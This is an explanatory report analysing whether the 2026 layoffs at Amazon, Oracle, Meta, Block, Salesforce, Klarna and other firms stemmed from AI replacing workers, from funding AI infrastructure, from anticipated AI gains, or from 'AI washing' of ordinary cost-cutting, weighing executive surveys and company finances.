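| December 2026 | Glasser | Press | Better team structures |

These explanations can mostly be reconciled. Jassy's June forecast was about the future, and by saying "right now" in October he allowed that it could still come true. Amazon may have chosen which jobs to cut in order to remove organizational layers, and cut so many because of the cost of AI. The claim that the layoffs were not really financial is the hardest to accept, because a company can want lower costs without being in trouble, and Galetti had told staff that Amazon was moving resources.

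The timing partly supports Jassy. His campaign against bureaucracy began in 2024, when Amazon had $38.2 billion of free cash flow. But the two large rounds of layoffs came only after free cash flow had begun to fall. It was down to $14.8 billion in the 12 months to September 2025 and to $1.2 billion by March 2026 (Amazon, 2026). Jassy probably wanted fewer layers of management whatever AI cost, but it is doubtful that Amazon would have cut 30,000 jobs so quickly without the AI spending.

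### Oracle: savings at a company short of cash

Oracle spent $23.7 billion more than its operations brought in during the year to May 2026, according to Rallies. It spent $55.7 billion on property and equipment, so its operations must have brought in about $32 billion. That means it spent $1.74 on property and equipment for every dollar its operations brought in. Amazon spent about $1.25 for every dollar in the 12 months to September.

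A company can cover such a gap from its reserves, by borrowing or by selling new shares. In February 2026 Oracle said it expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year through debt and share sales. Saving on payroll doesn't dilute existing owners, as selling new shares does, or depend on lenders, who charge more or stop lending if they doubt that a borrower's future cash flow will cover its debts.

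On the assumptions in the table, the smaller workforce saves Oracle $5.25 billion a year, which would close about 22% of the gap. That saving equals 16% of Oracle's operating cash flow, while Amazon's estimated saving equals about 4% of Amazon's. If Oracle had to borrow the $5.25 billion every year for five years instead, it would owe an extra $26 billion and, at an assumed rate of 6%, would then pay almost $1.6 billion a year in interest.

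The layoffs did little for Oracle's cash in the fiscal year it made them. Oracle sent the large batch of termination emails on 31 March, two months before the year ended. Even if all 21,000 people left that day, two months of savings would be about $875 million, less than half of the $1.84 billion that Oracle spent on severance and other exit costs. Some people left earlier, so the true saving was larger, but most of the benefit falls in later years. At $5.25 billion a year, the savings would cover the exit costs in a little over four months.

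Oracle left room for further cuts in June, when it estimated that its restructuring plan would cost up to $2.1 billion, about $300 million more than it had recorded by then, according to RTTNews. It said that it would continue to adjust its workforce and warned investors that the restructuring could reduce productivity and leave it short of skilled people in some roles. Companies list many remote risks in such filings, but the warning counts somewhat against the view that AI had already taken over the work.

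The Next Web describes the money Oracle saved on staff as "redirected" into data centres. Nobody can trace the money that precisely, for the same reason as at Atlassian. But Oracle's accounts fit self-funding better than those of the other companies in this section, because its payroll shrank, its capital spending more than doubled, and it needed the cash.

Some evidence also suggests that AI replaced workers. Oracle told investors that adopting AI had reduced its workforce. A strategist who had worked there for more than ten years, whom The Irish Times calls Lindsay, said that managers had pressed staff to use AI and that "they were using us to train something" that would eventually replace them. She was in a legal dispute with Oracle at the time, and after being laid off she could not see whether software was doing her job. Her account is better evidence of what Oracle hoped its tools would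 do than of what they could do by March.

If both explanations are partly true, the need for cash probably had more influence on how many people Oracle cut. Oracle could save money even if its tools did not match the departed employees' output. The tools only had to be good or promising enough for managers to accept the risk of working with fewer people.

### Google: similar spending without a company-wide layoff

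Google did not announce any company-wide layoff blamed on AI in 2026, although its capital spending is close to Amazon's and its programmers have equally good AI tools. This suggests that neither factor is enough by itself to force a mass layoff. The BBC removed Google from Hays's article because the article had cited remarks by Google's finance chief that were not about staff.

Google has made smaller cuts team by team since its last company-wide layoff, of about 12,000 people, in January 2023. In 2025 it also offered voluntary exit packages to US employees in several divisions, including Android, search and YouTube. Layoff counts don't include people who accept these packages, but Google still saves their salaries.

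Part of the difference between Google and Amazon may therefore come from how each reduced its staff. Voluntary exits hurt morale less, but a company that relies on them cannot fully control who leaves or how quickly the savings arrive. Google could wait for those savings, but Oracle was much less able to.

A company can spend about $180 billion in a year on AI infrastructure without announcing a mass layoff. Amazon, which brings in far more cash than Oracle, presumably could have done the same. According to 鲍, Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon had the means to fund its plan. The comparison with Google has limits, since Google may have had fewer unnecessary layers or may cut jobs later.

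### Whether small savings matter

AI spending may have contributed to the layoffs even though the savings cover little of it. Hays acknowledges that Amazon plans to spend far more on AI than 30,000 employees cost, but quotes two people who think the savings still matter. Terrence Rohan, a technology investor who has sat on many company boards, says that big technology companies are "playing a game of inches", in which even a slight improvement helps. Anne Hoecker, who leads the technology practice at the consultancy Bain, says that layoffs show investors "some discipline" when they are worried about the cost of AI.

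Rohan's point is well supported for profit. Amazon's operating income was $10.7 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. A saving of $7.5 billion a year would be about $1.9 billion a quarter, or roughly a sixth of that increase. Another sixth came from not repeating the $1.8 billion severance charge that reduced profit in 2025. Sums of this size barely change the cash bill for data centres, but they matter to a chief executive who wants to report a record margin while depreciation rises.

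Hoecker's argument is plausible because investors did worry about the spending. Amazon's shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading when it announced the $200 billion plan, according to FreightWaves' *Amazon posts Q4 gains from fulfillment orders and faster last-mile delivery*. Managers about to ask shareholders to accept years of heavy spending may well want to show that they are strict about other costs.

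But it only partly fits Amazon's behaviour. A layoff signals financial discipline most clearly if managers present it as a way to save money, and Jassy told investors in October 2025 that Amazon's cuts were not. Olsavsky's promise of efficiencies was closer to that signal, but it came after Amazon had announced all 30,000 cuts. In July the company also added $20 billion to its spending plan, more than two and a half years' worth of the estimated payroll saving.

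Any reassurance to investors did not last, either. When Amazon reported its record margin in October 2026, its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading, partly because investors were worried about how much cash it was using, D'Innocenzio reported. Shares in Alphabet, which had made no mass layoff, had fallen sharply that day after it also reported using more cash. Investors seem to have been worried mainly about the cost of the data centres, which neither company could offset by cutting staff.

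## Cutting staff before AI can do the work

Job cuts could cover only a small part of what Amazon and Meta spend on AI. Managers may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work soon. In that case, they dismiss people first and leave the remaining staff to work out how to manage with fewer people. Mark Zuckerberg based his plan for Meta partly on such a forecast, and he later admitted that AI agents had progressed more slowly than he expected.

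### Why managers cut early

Suppose each person on a team of 100 is paid $100,000 a year, and their manager expects AI to be able to do the work of 20 of them a year from now. Cutting those 20 jobs today saves $2 million in pay over the year, but none of that saving comes from AI, because it can't do the work yet. The other 80 people each have to produce 25% more, or the company gets less done. Unless the 20 people's work was worth less than their pay, the company would do better to wait.

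Companies still have reasons to cut staff early. A team that has lost a fifth of its people has to reorganise its work at once, and may start using AI in ways that a full team would have put off. An executive may also think that one large layoff does less harm than several small ones, as Jack Dorsey argued at Block.

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Irish Times that she increasingly sees boards order companies to automate "vast swathes" of customer service, which the boards regard as a cost. Another research firm, Gartner (2026), surveyed 321 heads of customer service, and 80% reported pressure to change their workforce because of AI.

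Managers who have already spent heavily on AI also need to show a return, and cutting payroll is a quick way to do that. Ma (2026), in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, describes research on five years of announcements by US public companies. Announcements of AI-related job cuts became more frequent as announcements of AI investment did. Some companies cut staff before they invested, to free money for AI, while others cut because of what they expected AI to do.

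A chief executive who worries about falling behind rivals may copy their early cuts even when waiting would be better for the company. A company that waits will have higher costs than its rivals if the tools improve. If the tools disappoint, a chief executive who cut early won't look unusually foolish, because the rivals made the same mistake.

### What executives told researchers

Surveys of executives differ widely on how common it is to cut staff before AI can do the work. *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (Return on AI Institute, 2026) reports a survey by the institute's founders Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan. Only 2% of organisations had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. But 60% had cut staff, or planned to, in anticipation of AI, according to HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*.

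The "thirty times" in the title is 60% divided by 2%. The 60% covers organisations that had made or planned cuts of any size, while the 2% covers only those that had made large ones, so a small cut by a company whose AI was already working would appear in neither figure. Both figures also count organisations rather than jobs, so the ratio doesn't mean that 30 people lose their jobs because of a forecast for each person AI replaces.

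According to the institute's press release, nearly 90% of the surveyed organisations had "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI, but *Expected AI gains prompt hiring freezes before returns are proven* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the survey's figure as almost 60%. The higher figure may combine organisations that cut staff with others that only slowed their hiring.

Economists working with central banks found much smaller effects when they surveyed a broad range of firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked executives how AI had changed employment at their firms over the past three years, and how they expected it to over the next three. More than 90% reported no effect so far. For the next three years, 63% expected no effect, 26% expected AI to reduce employment and the rest expected it to add jobs.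 On average, they expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, with larger falls in the United States (1.2%) and the United Kingdom (1.4%).

Those averages depend on how Yotzov and colleagues turned the answers into numbers. Executives chose from five bands, and the researchers counted any expected fall of more than 5% as 7.5%, so a company that planned to cut 40% of its staff, as Block did, would count as 7.5%. About 8% of firms chose that band. If those firms cut 20% on average, the overall fall would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%.

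*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of US finance chiefs to estimate a similarly small effect, with AI lowering total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected to reduce their staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected to increase theirs slightly.

Gartner (2026) surveyed executives at large companies that were already testing or using AI agents or other automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the share was nearly the same at companies with high returns from the technology as at those with modest or negative returns. Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin concluded that cuts "may create budget room, but they do not create return".

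That conclusion goes further than the finding supports. Companies may cut staff because their AI tools work well and they need fewer people, or because the tools work badly and they want to recover what they spent on them. Both groups would then report reductions at similar rates, even though the first group's cuts paid off. But the result is evidence against treating a layoff as a sign that a company's AI is working.

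| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on AI Institute | 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries | Published March 2026 | 2% had made large cuts after putting AI to use |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | November 2025 to January 2026 | AI expected to cut jobs by 0.7% over three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Nearly 750 finance chiefs | November 2025 to January 2026 | AI expected to cut jobs by less than 0.4% in 2026 |
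| Gartner, large companies | 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion | July to September 2025 | About 80% reported workforce reductions |
| Gartner, customer service | 321 heads of customer service | September to October 2025 | 31% had made or planned AI-driven layoffs by March 2027 |

### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because one survey counts companies and another counts jobs. If 60% of firms each cut 1.2% of their staff and the rest cut nobody, total employment falls by about 0.7%. Cuts of that size are common, since Gartner's *Why Your Headcount Strategy Matters More Than AI Downsizing* puts the effect on headcount at between 0% and 3% for AI projects that help employees do more.

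The surveys also cover different companies. Gartner's 350 executives all worked for large employers that had adopted automation, whereas a broad sample includes many firms that barely use AI. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up survey of US executives in March. More than half expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI that year, so their firms have little reason to dismiss anyone because of it. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800.

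These differences don't fully explain how 60% of organisations in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey could have cut staff, or planned to, in anticipation of AI when more than 90% of executives in the broader survey reported no effect on employment. The wording of the questions may account for part of the gap. An executive who left posts empty because AI might soon do the work could truthfully answer that AI itself had not changed anything yet. Davenport and Srinivasan's respondents may also have been more involved with AI, as 90% said they were getting at least moderate value from it.

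The economists' surveys are the better guide to the number of jobs at stake. The economists recruited executives whose identities they had checked, and the executives' past forecasts of employment at their own companies had been fairly accurate. The Return on AI Institute sells advice on getting value from AI, and its survey is more useful for identifying a motive for the cuts than for estimating the share of employers that act on it.

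None of these surveys asked about the tools available in late 2026. Vanessa Parli of Stanford University told CIO Dive that companies have tended to expect larger headcount reductions than they make. But agents improved considerably during 2026, so executives who based their answers on the previous winter's tools may have expected too little of AI.

Much of the expected fall in headcount would never appear in a layoff announcement. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the UK firms that expected to shrink how they would do it, and the firms expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. In Gartner's survey, 63% of customer service heads were shrinking their teams through attrition, twice the share that had made or planned layoffs. A hiring freeze is less risky than a layoff because it requires no severance pay and the company can end it if the AI tools work less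 well than expected.

### How early cuts go wrong

A manager can overestimate how much work an AI tool saves by counting the queries it resolves instead of the time they take. Suppose a customer service team receives 1,000 queries a day, of which 700 are easy and take five minutes each, and 300 are hard and take 20 minutes each. The easy ones take 3,500 minutes and the hard ones 6,000. An AI agent that handles every easy query resolves 70% of the queries but saves only 37% of the time. If the company cuts 70% of the team, the remaining staff have 2,850 minutes a day for 6,000 minutes of work.

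The remaining staff also have the work that requires the most experience. Staff who have dealt with a product for years remember which faults recur and which customers have unusual arrangements, and much of that is not written down where an AI agent could read it. The company may not find out what knowledge it has lost until a difficult case arrives.

The extra work can fall to people the tool was never meant to replace. Vinny Costa, a software engineer who worked for a large gaming company until the end of 2025, told LeadDev (*The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing*, 2026) that AI coding tools made more work for product managers, business analysts and middle managers, because programmers produced more and the others then had more decisions and meetings. A company that removes managers while its programmers speed up may create a bottleneck.

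Layoffs can also discourage people from using AI. Ma and his colleagues analysed employee reviews on the website Glassdoor and found that comments about AI became much more negative after companies announced AI-related job cuts. Firms whose employees felt worse about AI were also less productive. Ma concludes that the layoffs cancel out some of AI's benefits. That is plausible, since people who fear for their jobs have little reason to show a manager how to automate their work. But low productivity could also make employees feel worse about AI, because those at a struggling company have more to fear from any new technology.

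### Klarna: from 700 agents to 853

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, made one of the best-known claims about AI replacing staff. In 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents, according to Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs*. By November 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had raised the figure to 853 and put the saving at about $60 million, CXM (2025) reported.

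Both figures estimate how many agents Klarna would have needed to do the assistant's work, not how many people it dismissed. Some of those agents might have worked for contractors or never been hired.

Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half* reports that Klarna's workforce fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 through a hiring freeze and attrition, an average decline of about 19% a year. Klarna used some of the savings to raise the average pay of remaining staff by nearly 60%, which would have helped it keep people it could not easily replace.

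AI can't account for the whole reduction. Klarna had about 5,000 employees when it adopted the business version of ChatGPT in 2023, according to Computer Weekly, so about a fifth of the reduction came earlier. Even if all 853 agents would have been on Klarna's own payroll, they would account for only a third of the reduction. Other uses of AI, such as in marketing, may explain some of the rest. As its workforce shrank, Klarna's third-quarter revenue rose from $433 million in 2022 to $903 million in 2025.

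Klarna also returned some of the work to people. Chum (2026) reports that the company found it needed experts for complicated cases. The article's headline, *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 workers"), conflicts with the account of a hiring freeze and probably comes from misreading the assistant's estimated workload as a layoff. The return to human staff doesn't contradict the rise in that estimate from 700 to 853, because an assistant can answer more of the simple questions each year while the company finds it has too few people for the hard ones.

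Klarna was still growing in late 2026. Klarna (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue rose 27% to $1.04 billion, and Retail-News' *Payment* (2026) reported 12% growth in the third quarter and a smaller net loss than a year earlier. Klarna's hiring freeze did not ruin the business, but revenue from payments and loans is a poor measure of how well a company answers its customers.

### Salesforce: from 9,000 support staff to 5,000

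Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, cut its support staff faster. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI had helped reduce the team from 9,000 to about 5,000, "because I need less heads". If customers needed as much help as before, AI would have to save about 44% of the team's hours to justify the cut.

That is more believable in customer support than across a whole company, because so many support queries are alike. But Salesforce also sells AI agents, under the name Agentforce, so it has a good reason to say that its own worked. Agentforce's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in May 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*. The drop of 4,000 may also include people who moved to other jobs at Salesforce, so fewer than 4,000 may have been laid off.

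Salesforce made further cuts in 2026, but they fit Benioff's account less well. In August it gave notice that it would lay off 133 of its about 80,000 employees, in its third round of layoffs that year. The filings did not mention AI, and many of the jobs being cut in Washington state were in engineering. The next month, Kelly (2026) reported in *‘We remain true to our mission’* that Salesforce planned to increase hiring in the United Kingdom.

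The company still seems convinced that AI can handle customer service. In June Salesforce (2026) agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Fin, whose AI agent answers customers' queries by chat, email and phone. It said Fin's technology would complement Agentforce, which suggests its own agents could still be improved nine months after the support cuts became known. We can't tell from the purchase, the layoffs or the hiring plans whether Salesforce had cut too many support jobs, because none of them shows the size of the support team in late 2026.

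### Employers that rehired

Rehiring would be one sign that many employers cut too early. HCAMag cites research by Careerminds, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, on employers that had cut roles because of AI. Nearly a third had rehired for between 25% and 50% of those roles, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. These figures imply that the average employer in the survey refilled at least about a quarter of the roles it cut.

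That failure rate would be remarkably high, and far above the rate at Block, where the known rehires were a handful out of 4,000. Employers that regret a layoff may be more willing to answer questions about it, so the Careerminds figures are better evidence that rehiring happens than of how often it happens.

The other widely quoted figure is Forrester's forecast, reported by LeadDev, that employers would "quietly" reverse more than half of AI-attributed layoffs. Custers writes in *You Cannot Replace the Wisdom You Have Already Fired* that Forrester also found that 55% of employers already regretted laying people off because of AI. Employers who regret layoffs won't necessarily rehire, since a manager can regret how a layoff went and still not want the jobs back.

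Hiring after automation doesn't always reverse a cut, either. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (Habtoor Research, 2026) cites IBM, which automated about 94% of its routine human-resources requests and then announced plans to triple entry-level hiring in the United States. The paper attributes the plan to the few requests that IBM could not safely leave to machines. But the remaining 6% seems like far too little work for so many new people, and IBM probably wanted most of them for something else.

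Forrester also expects employers to refill many of the jobs offshore or at lower pay, according to Custers. An employer that does this has replaced its staff with cheaper workers, not AI, even if it believed at the time that AI was the reason for the layoff. Someone who checks only whether laid-off employees return to their old jobs would miss these replacements.

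## The charge that AI is an excuse

Many critics of the 2026 layoffs suspected that employers would have cut the same jobs anyway and named AI because it sounded better, which is worse than cutting jobs too early by misjudging what AI can do. Within days of Block's announcement, Bloomberg Law's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) described "deep cynicism" about companies that use the fear of AI to disguise ordinary cost-cutting.

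### How "AI washing" came to mean layoffs

The term "AI washing" began as a complaint about marketing. Gartner (2017) used it for software vendors applying the AI label "a little too indiscriminately". It compared this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. By then, more than 1,000 vendors said they sold AI or used it in their products.

US regulators later took up the complaint. In February 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, warned businesses against making AI claims they couldn't support. That December, Gary Gensler, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told companies to avoid AI washing, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). In March 2024 the SEC announced settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

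By January 2026 Forrester was applying the term "AI washing" to layoffs. It said that many companies announcing AI-related cuts "do not have mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles", according to PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought this use of the term to a much larger audience in February, when he told the broadcaster CNBC-TV18 at a summit in India that some companies were "blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do". Forrester had used the term for layoffs before him, and Gartner had used it for products almost nine years earlier, although Fortune (2026) later listed Altman among the people who had coined it.

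Altman's wording matches the counterfactual test, because it covers only layoffs that would have happened without AI. In the same answer, he said that AI was also displacing some workers and that he didn't know the proportions. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, also reports that Altman expected the effect on jobs to become "palpable" within a few years. Altman has commercial reasons both to downplay and to emphasise that effect, because public anger about layoffs is bad for OpenAI, but many customers buy its products because they hope to save labour.

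Forrester's wider definition of AI washing also covers companies that cut staff too early, in anticipation of AI's benefits, as Fortune (2026) noted. The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* quotes J.P. Gownder, a Forrester analyst, on chief executives who know little about AI, lay off 20% to 30% of their staff and expect AI to fill the gap. These executives are mistaken but believe their own explanation, so counting them as AI washers makes dishonesty look more common than the evidence shows.

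### Motive and opportunity

People who suspect that AI is an excuse point out that employers had other reasons to cut jobs. Naming AI is more flattering than admitting to most of these, because it suggests that a company is ahead of its rivals rather than that it hired badly. Outsiders also can't easily check which reason was the real one, so an employer can benefit from naming AI with little fear of exposure.

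Resume.org, a site for job seekers, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers, and 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders than citing financial constraints", according to The Daily Upside. But AI may still be a real reason for these decisions, since managers can have both reasons and emphasise the one that sounds better.

Allwork.Space reported that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics suspected some companies were presenting layoffs as good news to avoid admitting they had over-hired. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre, suggested that chief executives would rather talk about AI than tell investors they had handled tariffs and other policy changes badly.

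Blaming AI for layoffs does not make a company look good to every audience, however. Quasa's *CEOs Distance AI From Layoffs as Cited Cuts Persist* (2026) reports that in August 2026 senior executives at Etsy, Patreon and Microsoft all denied that they were directly replacing workers with AI, although they said it was changing how people worked. Andy Jassy had also played down AI's part in Amazon's cuts. These executives would have had no reason to reject the AI explanation if it were always the best one to give.

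Companies that use AI as an excuse also run some risk of exposure. Kelsey Szamet, an employment lawyer in Los Angeles, told LeadDev that a company's explanation may come under scrutiny if laid-off workers sue. That scrutiny would be a problem for a company that blamed AI in public while its managers wrote to each other about cutting costs.

Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* also treats two results from the firm's 2025 survey of business leaders as a sign that AI provides cover for cuts. Three-quarters agreed that AI isn't a replacement for employees, and 58% had slowed their hiring until they knew more about its effects. But the two answers are consistent, because managers who don't know what AI will do have a good reason to wait before hiring.

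Motive and opportunity don't show that a particular employer used AI as an excuse, because an honest employer would have had both. The charge is more convincing where the employer had strong other reasons to cut jobs.

### Over-hiring, interest rates and failed products

Technology companies hired fast when the pandemic moved work and shopping online. The table shows figures collected by TickerLeague for the number of staff at the end of each company's financial year, which is June for Atlassian.

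| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2019 to 2022 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 3,835 | 12,428 | 10,205 | +224% | −18% |
| Meta | 44,942 | 86,482 | 78,865 | +92% | −9% |
| Atlassian | 3,616 | 8,813 | 13,813 | +144% | +57% |

The over-hiring explanation fits Block best. Its workforce more than tripled in three years and grew by 46% in 2022 alone, Payments Dive reported. Even after cutting 4,000 jobs, it would have over 50% more employees than in 2019.

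Meta had already corrected its pandemic hiring. Its 2022 headcount still includes most of the 11,000 people it laid off that November, and a year later it had 67,317 employees. Its revenue per employee fell from $1.6 million in 2019 to $1.3 million in 2022, then rose to $2 million in 2023 and $2.5 million in 2025. Meta added about 11,500 people in 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 cuts took it back to about 67,500, nearly the same as at the end of 2023. If Meta hired too many people, the 2026 cuts correspond to hiring after the pandemic boom.

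Atlassian kept growing, and its revenue grew faster than its headcount. Revenue per employee rose from $318,000 in 2022 to $378,000 in 2025, according to TickerLeague. The company cut 1,600 jobs, close to the 1,656 it had added in the year to June 2025. It may have hired too many people that year, but that hiring is hard to attribute to the pandemic.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks the excess is far larger. He said on the 20VC podcast that every large company is overstaffed by at least 25%, most by 50% and many by 75%, and that AI now gives them a "silver bullet excuse". A company overstaffed by 25% employs 125 people to do the work of 100, so it could cut 20% of them and still do the same work. A company overstaffed by 75% could cut 43%, slightly more than Block did, without any AI tools. Andreessen's percentages are an investor's impressions, not measurements, but they show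 that how much of a layoff overstaffing could explain depends heavily on how overstaffed the company was, which outsiders don't know.

Higher interest rates gave companies another reason to employ fewer people. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. Technology companies often pay engineers today for products that earn money years later, and higher rates reduce the present value of those earnings. Earnings of $1 million ten years from now are worth about $820,000 today to an investor who requires a 2% annual return, but only about $510,000 to one who requires 7%. Some projects that justified hiring in 2021 no longer did two years later.

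The timing of the rise in interest rates fits the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 better than those of 2026. The Federal Reserve began lowering rates in September 2024, well before Block, Atlassian and Meta made these cuts. Rates were still far above their 2021 level, though, and companies can take years to abandon projects. O'Brien (2025) reported in *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse* that US tech job postings in July 2025 were 36% below their level in early 2020, so hiring had already fallen sharply before the coding agents of 2026 arrived.

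Slower growth explains less of the layoffs at Atlassian and Block. Atlassian's revenue rose 22% in the quarter to June 2025, and by the end of that year both its revenue and Block's gross profit were growing slightly faster. Gimbel may be right that executives at other employers are hiding weak results, but these two companies reported strong results.

Failed products are a more likely explanation for layoffs at Meta than at the other companies. Its Reality Labs division employed 15,000 people in January 2026, about a fifth of the company. In March, Meta announced that it would close its metaverse platform, Horizon Worlds, by June. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney pointed out that without a breakdown of the later cuts, Meta might be presenting layoffs caused by an earlier failure as a gain from AI. But Meta's April memo gave efficiency and the cost of other investments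 as reasons for the cuts, so the criticism applies more to commentators who credited AI tools than to what Meta told its staff.

### Where the experts differ

Two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute doubt that automation explains the announcements. Carl-Benedikt Frey told the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times republished, that he had seen no compelling evidence that the companies were automating much work. He believed they had announced many of the cuts to "impress" investors. According to TechSpot, his colleague Fabian Stephany said companies were "scapegoating" AI and was sceptical that the layoffs came from real efficiency gains.

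Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, also finds the big layoff announcements hard to believe, but she thinks AI has enabled much of the decline in hiring. People can do a little more with the same resources, so companies have "got away with not hiring at the usual rate". For example, a tool that saves each employee a few hours a week might let a company manage without replacing everyone who leaves, even though it wouldn't make whole jobs unnecessary at once.

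Anne Hoecker of the consultancy Bain is more impressed by the tools. In March, she told Hays that the change was partly in the story companies were telling and partly a "step change" in productivity. She said company leaders were finding that fewer people really could do the same amount of work. Bain advises companies on such changes, so she hears directly from executives but also has a professional interest in the subject.

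The investor Terrence Rohan took a similar middle position. "Pointing to AI makes a better blog post," he said, and it makes an executive look less like someone who only wants to cut costs. He added that AI generates 25% to 75% of the code at some of the companies he has backed. Programmers there use the tools heavily, but a company can spare a much smaller share of its staff than those percentages suggest.

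These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Hoecker is describing what the tools can do, while Frey, Stephany and Simon are judging whether the tools explain the layoffs. Measured gains in finished software support Hoecker, since they would make up for a 10% job cut if output stayed flat. But the doubters are also right that the companies have published little evidence that such gains led them to cut those jobs.

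In the University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, draws a distinction that both sides can accept, between layoffs in which AI replaces workers and layoffs that fund a company's investment in AI. He puts Meta's cuts in the second group, saying that the people who left were "subsidising" its bet on the future. He also argues that over-hiring, investor pressure and real advances in AI can all contribute at once, though companies rarely mention them together. Jack Dorsey was a partial exception, since he conceded that Block had over-hired but still attributed the cuts to AI.

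Marc Benioff of Salesforce said in April that blaming AI was "the lazy way out" for some chief executives. He argued that no single explanation covered all the job cuts, because some companies were trying to meet financial commitments to data centres and others were adapting their teams to AI. He put the productivity gain among Salesforce's engineers at probably more than 30%, according to Business Today (2026), but said the company badly needed more engineers. With a 30% gain, Salesforce could have maintained its output with 23% fewer engineers, but at that point it was choosing to produce more.

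Benioff's explanations have changed. In January 2023, when Salesforce cut about a tenth of its staff, he said "We hired too many people", as Fortune (2023) reported. In August 2025 he said that AI was not causing mass layoffs of office workers, and little more than a month later he said that AI agents had allowed Salesforce to cut about 4,000 support jobs, according to Salesforce Ben. Each statement may have been true of the cuts he was discussing. But Salesforce sells AI agents, and it would benefit if customers believed that AI had replaced some of its own workers but was not causing layoffs at other companies.

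### Five tests for outsiders

Outsiders can still ask questions whose answers make it more or less likely that AI is an excuse. The table applies five of them to Block and to Salesforce's support team, because both companies claimed that AI let them employ fewer people.

| Test | Block, February 2026 | Salesforce support, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company name the tasks that AI does? | No | Yes, answering customers' queries |
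| Were the jobs ones that AI can do? | Some of them | Many of them |
| Had it cut jobs before without citing AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Did output hold up with fewer people? | Gross profit kept growing | Unclear |
| Did it refill the jobs or move the work abroad? | It refilled a handful | Unclear |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas and Lightcast ask companies to at least name the tasks involved. Szamet has a similar rule of thumb, that a company should be able to point to concrete changes in its organisation that resulted from AI. This test catches vague claims, but a company can pass it by describing a real tool that didn't influence the decision to cut jobs. An honest company can also fail it by keeping its methods secret so that rivals can't copy them.

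Researchers disagree about which jobs AI is most able to do. Research by Anthropic, which Gal cites, ranks programmers as the most exposed occupation, ahead of customer service and data entry. Michael O'Grady, a Forrester analyst, compared workers' skills with the abilities of AI models and found the greatest risk in office administration, sales, business and finance, with computing jobs making up only a small share of the likely losses. Anthropic's ranking suggests that AI could have done much of the work of the 900 people Atlassian cut in research and development, while O'Grady's analysis suggests that it is better suited to the roughly 1,000 jobs, mostly in sales, that Autodesk cut in January 2026. Both companies said they were moving money towards AI, so even if AI could do these jobs, that wouldn't prove that it took over the work.

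People are suspicious when a company that blames AI for layoffs has cut jobs before without mentioning it, and Hays reports that sceptics raised this against Dorsey. But so many technology companies cut jobs in 2022 and 2023 that earlier cuts are weak evidence that a company is using AI as an excuse. If 90% of the companies using AI as an excuse had made earlier cuts, and so had 80% of the honest ones, learning of a company's earlier cuts would raise the estimated chance that it was making an excuse from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). Earlier cuts also can't show whether AI tools have since become good enough to give the company a new reason for layoffs.

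A company's output after a layoff is better evidence against the claim that AI replaced workers than for it. If the company gets much less done, AI has probably not replaced the people who left. If output holds up, as it did at Block, AI may have replaced them, or the company may not have needed them.

Output per employee is also hard to judge when the remaining headcount is uncertain. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Block have?* gives 8,457 for June 2026, about 40% more than the "just under 6,000" that Block had announced. Outside estimates may be slow to register departures, and some employees outside the United States may still have been in consultation. The higher figure would make Block's output per employee look 29% lower.

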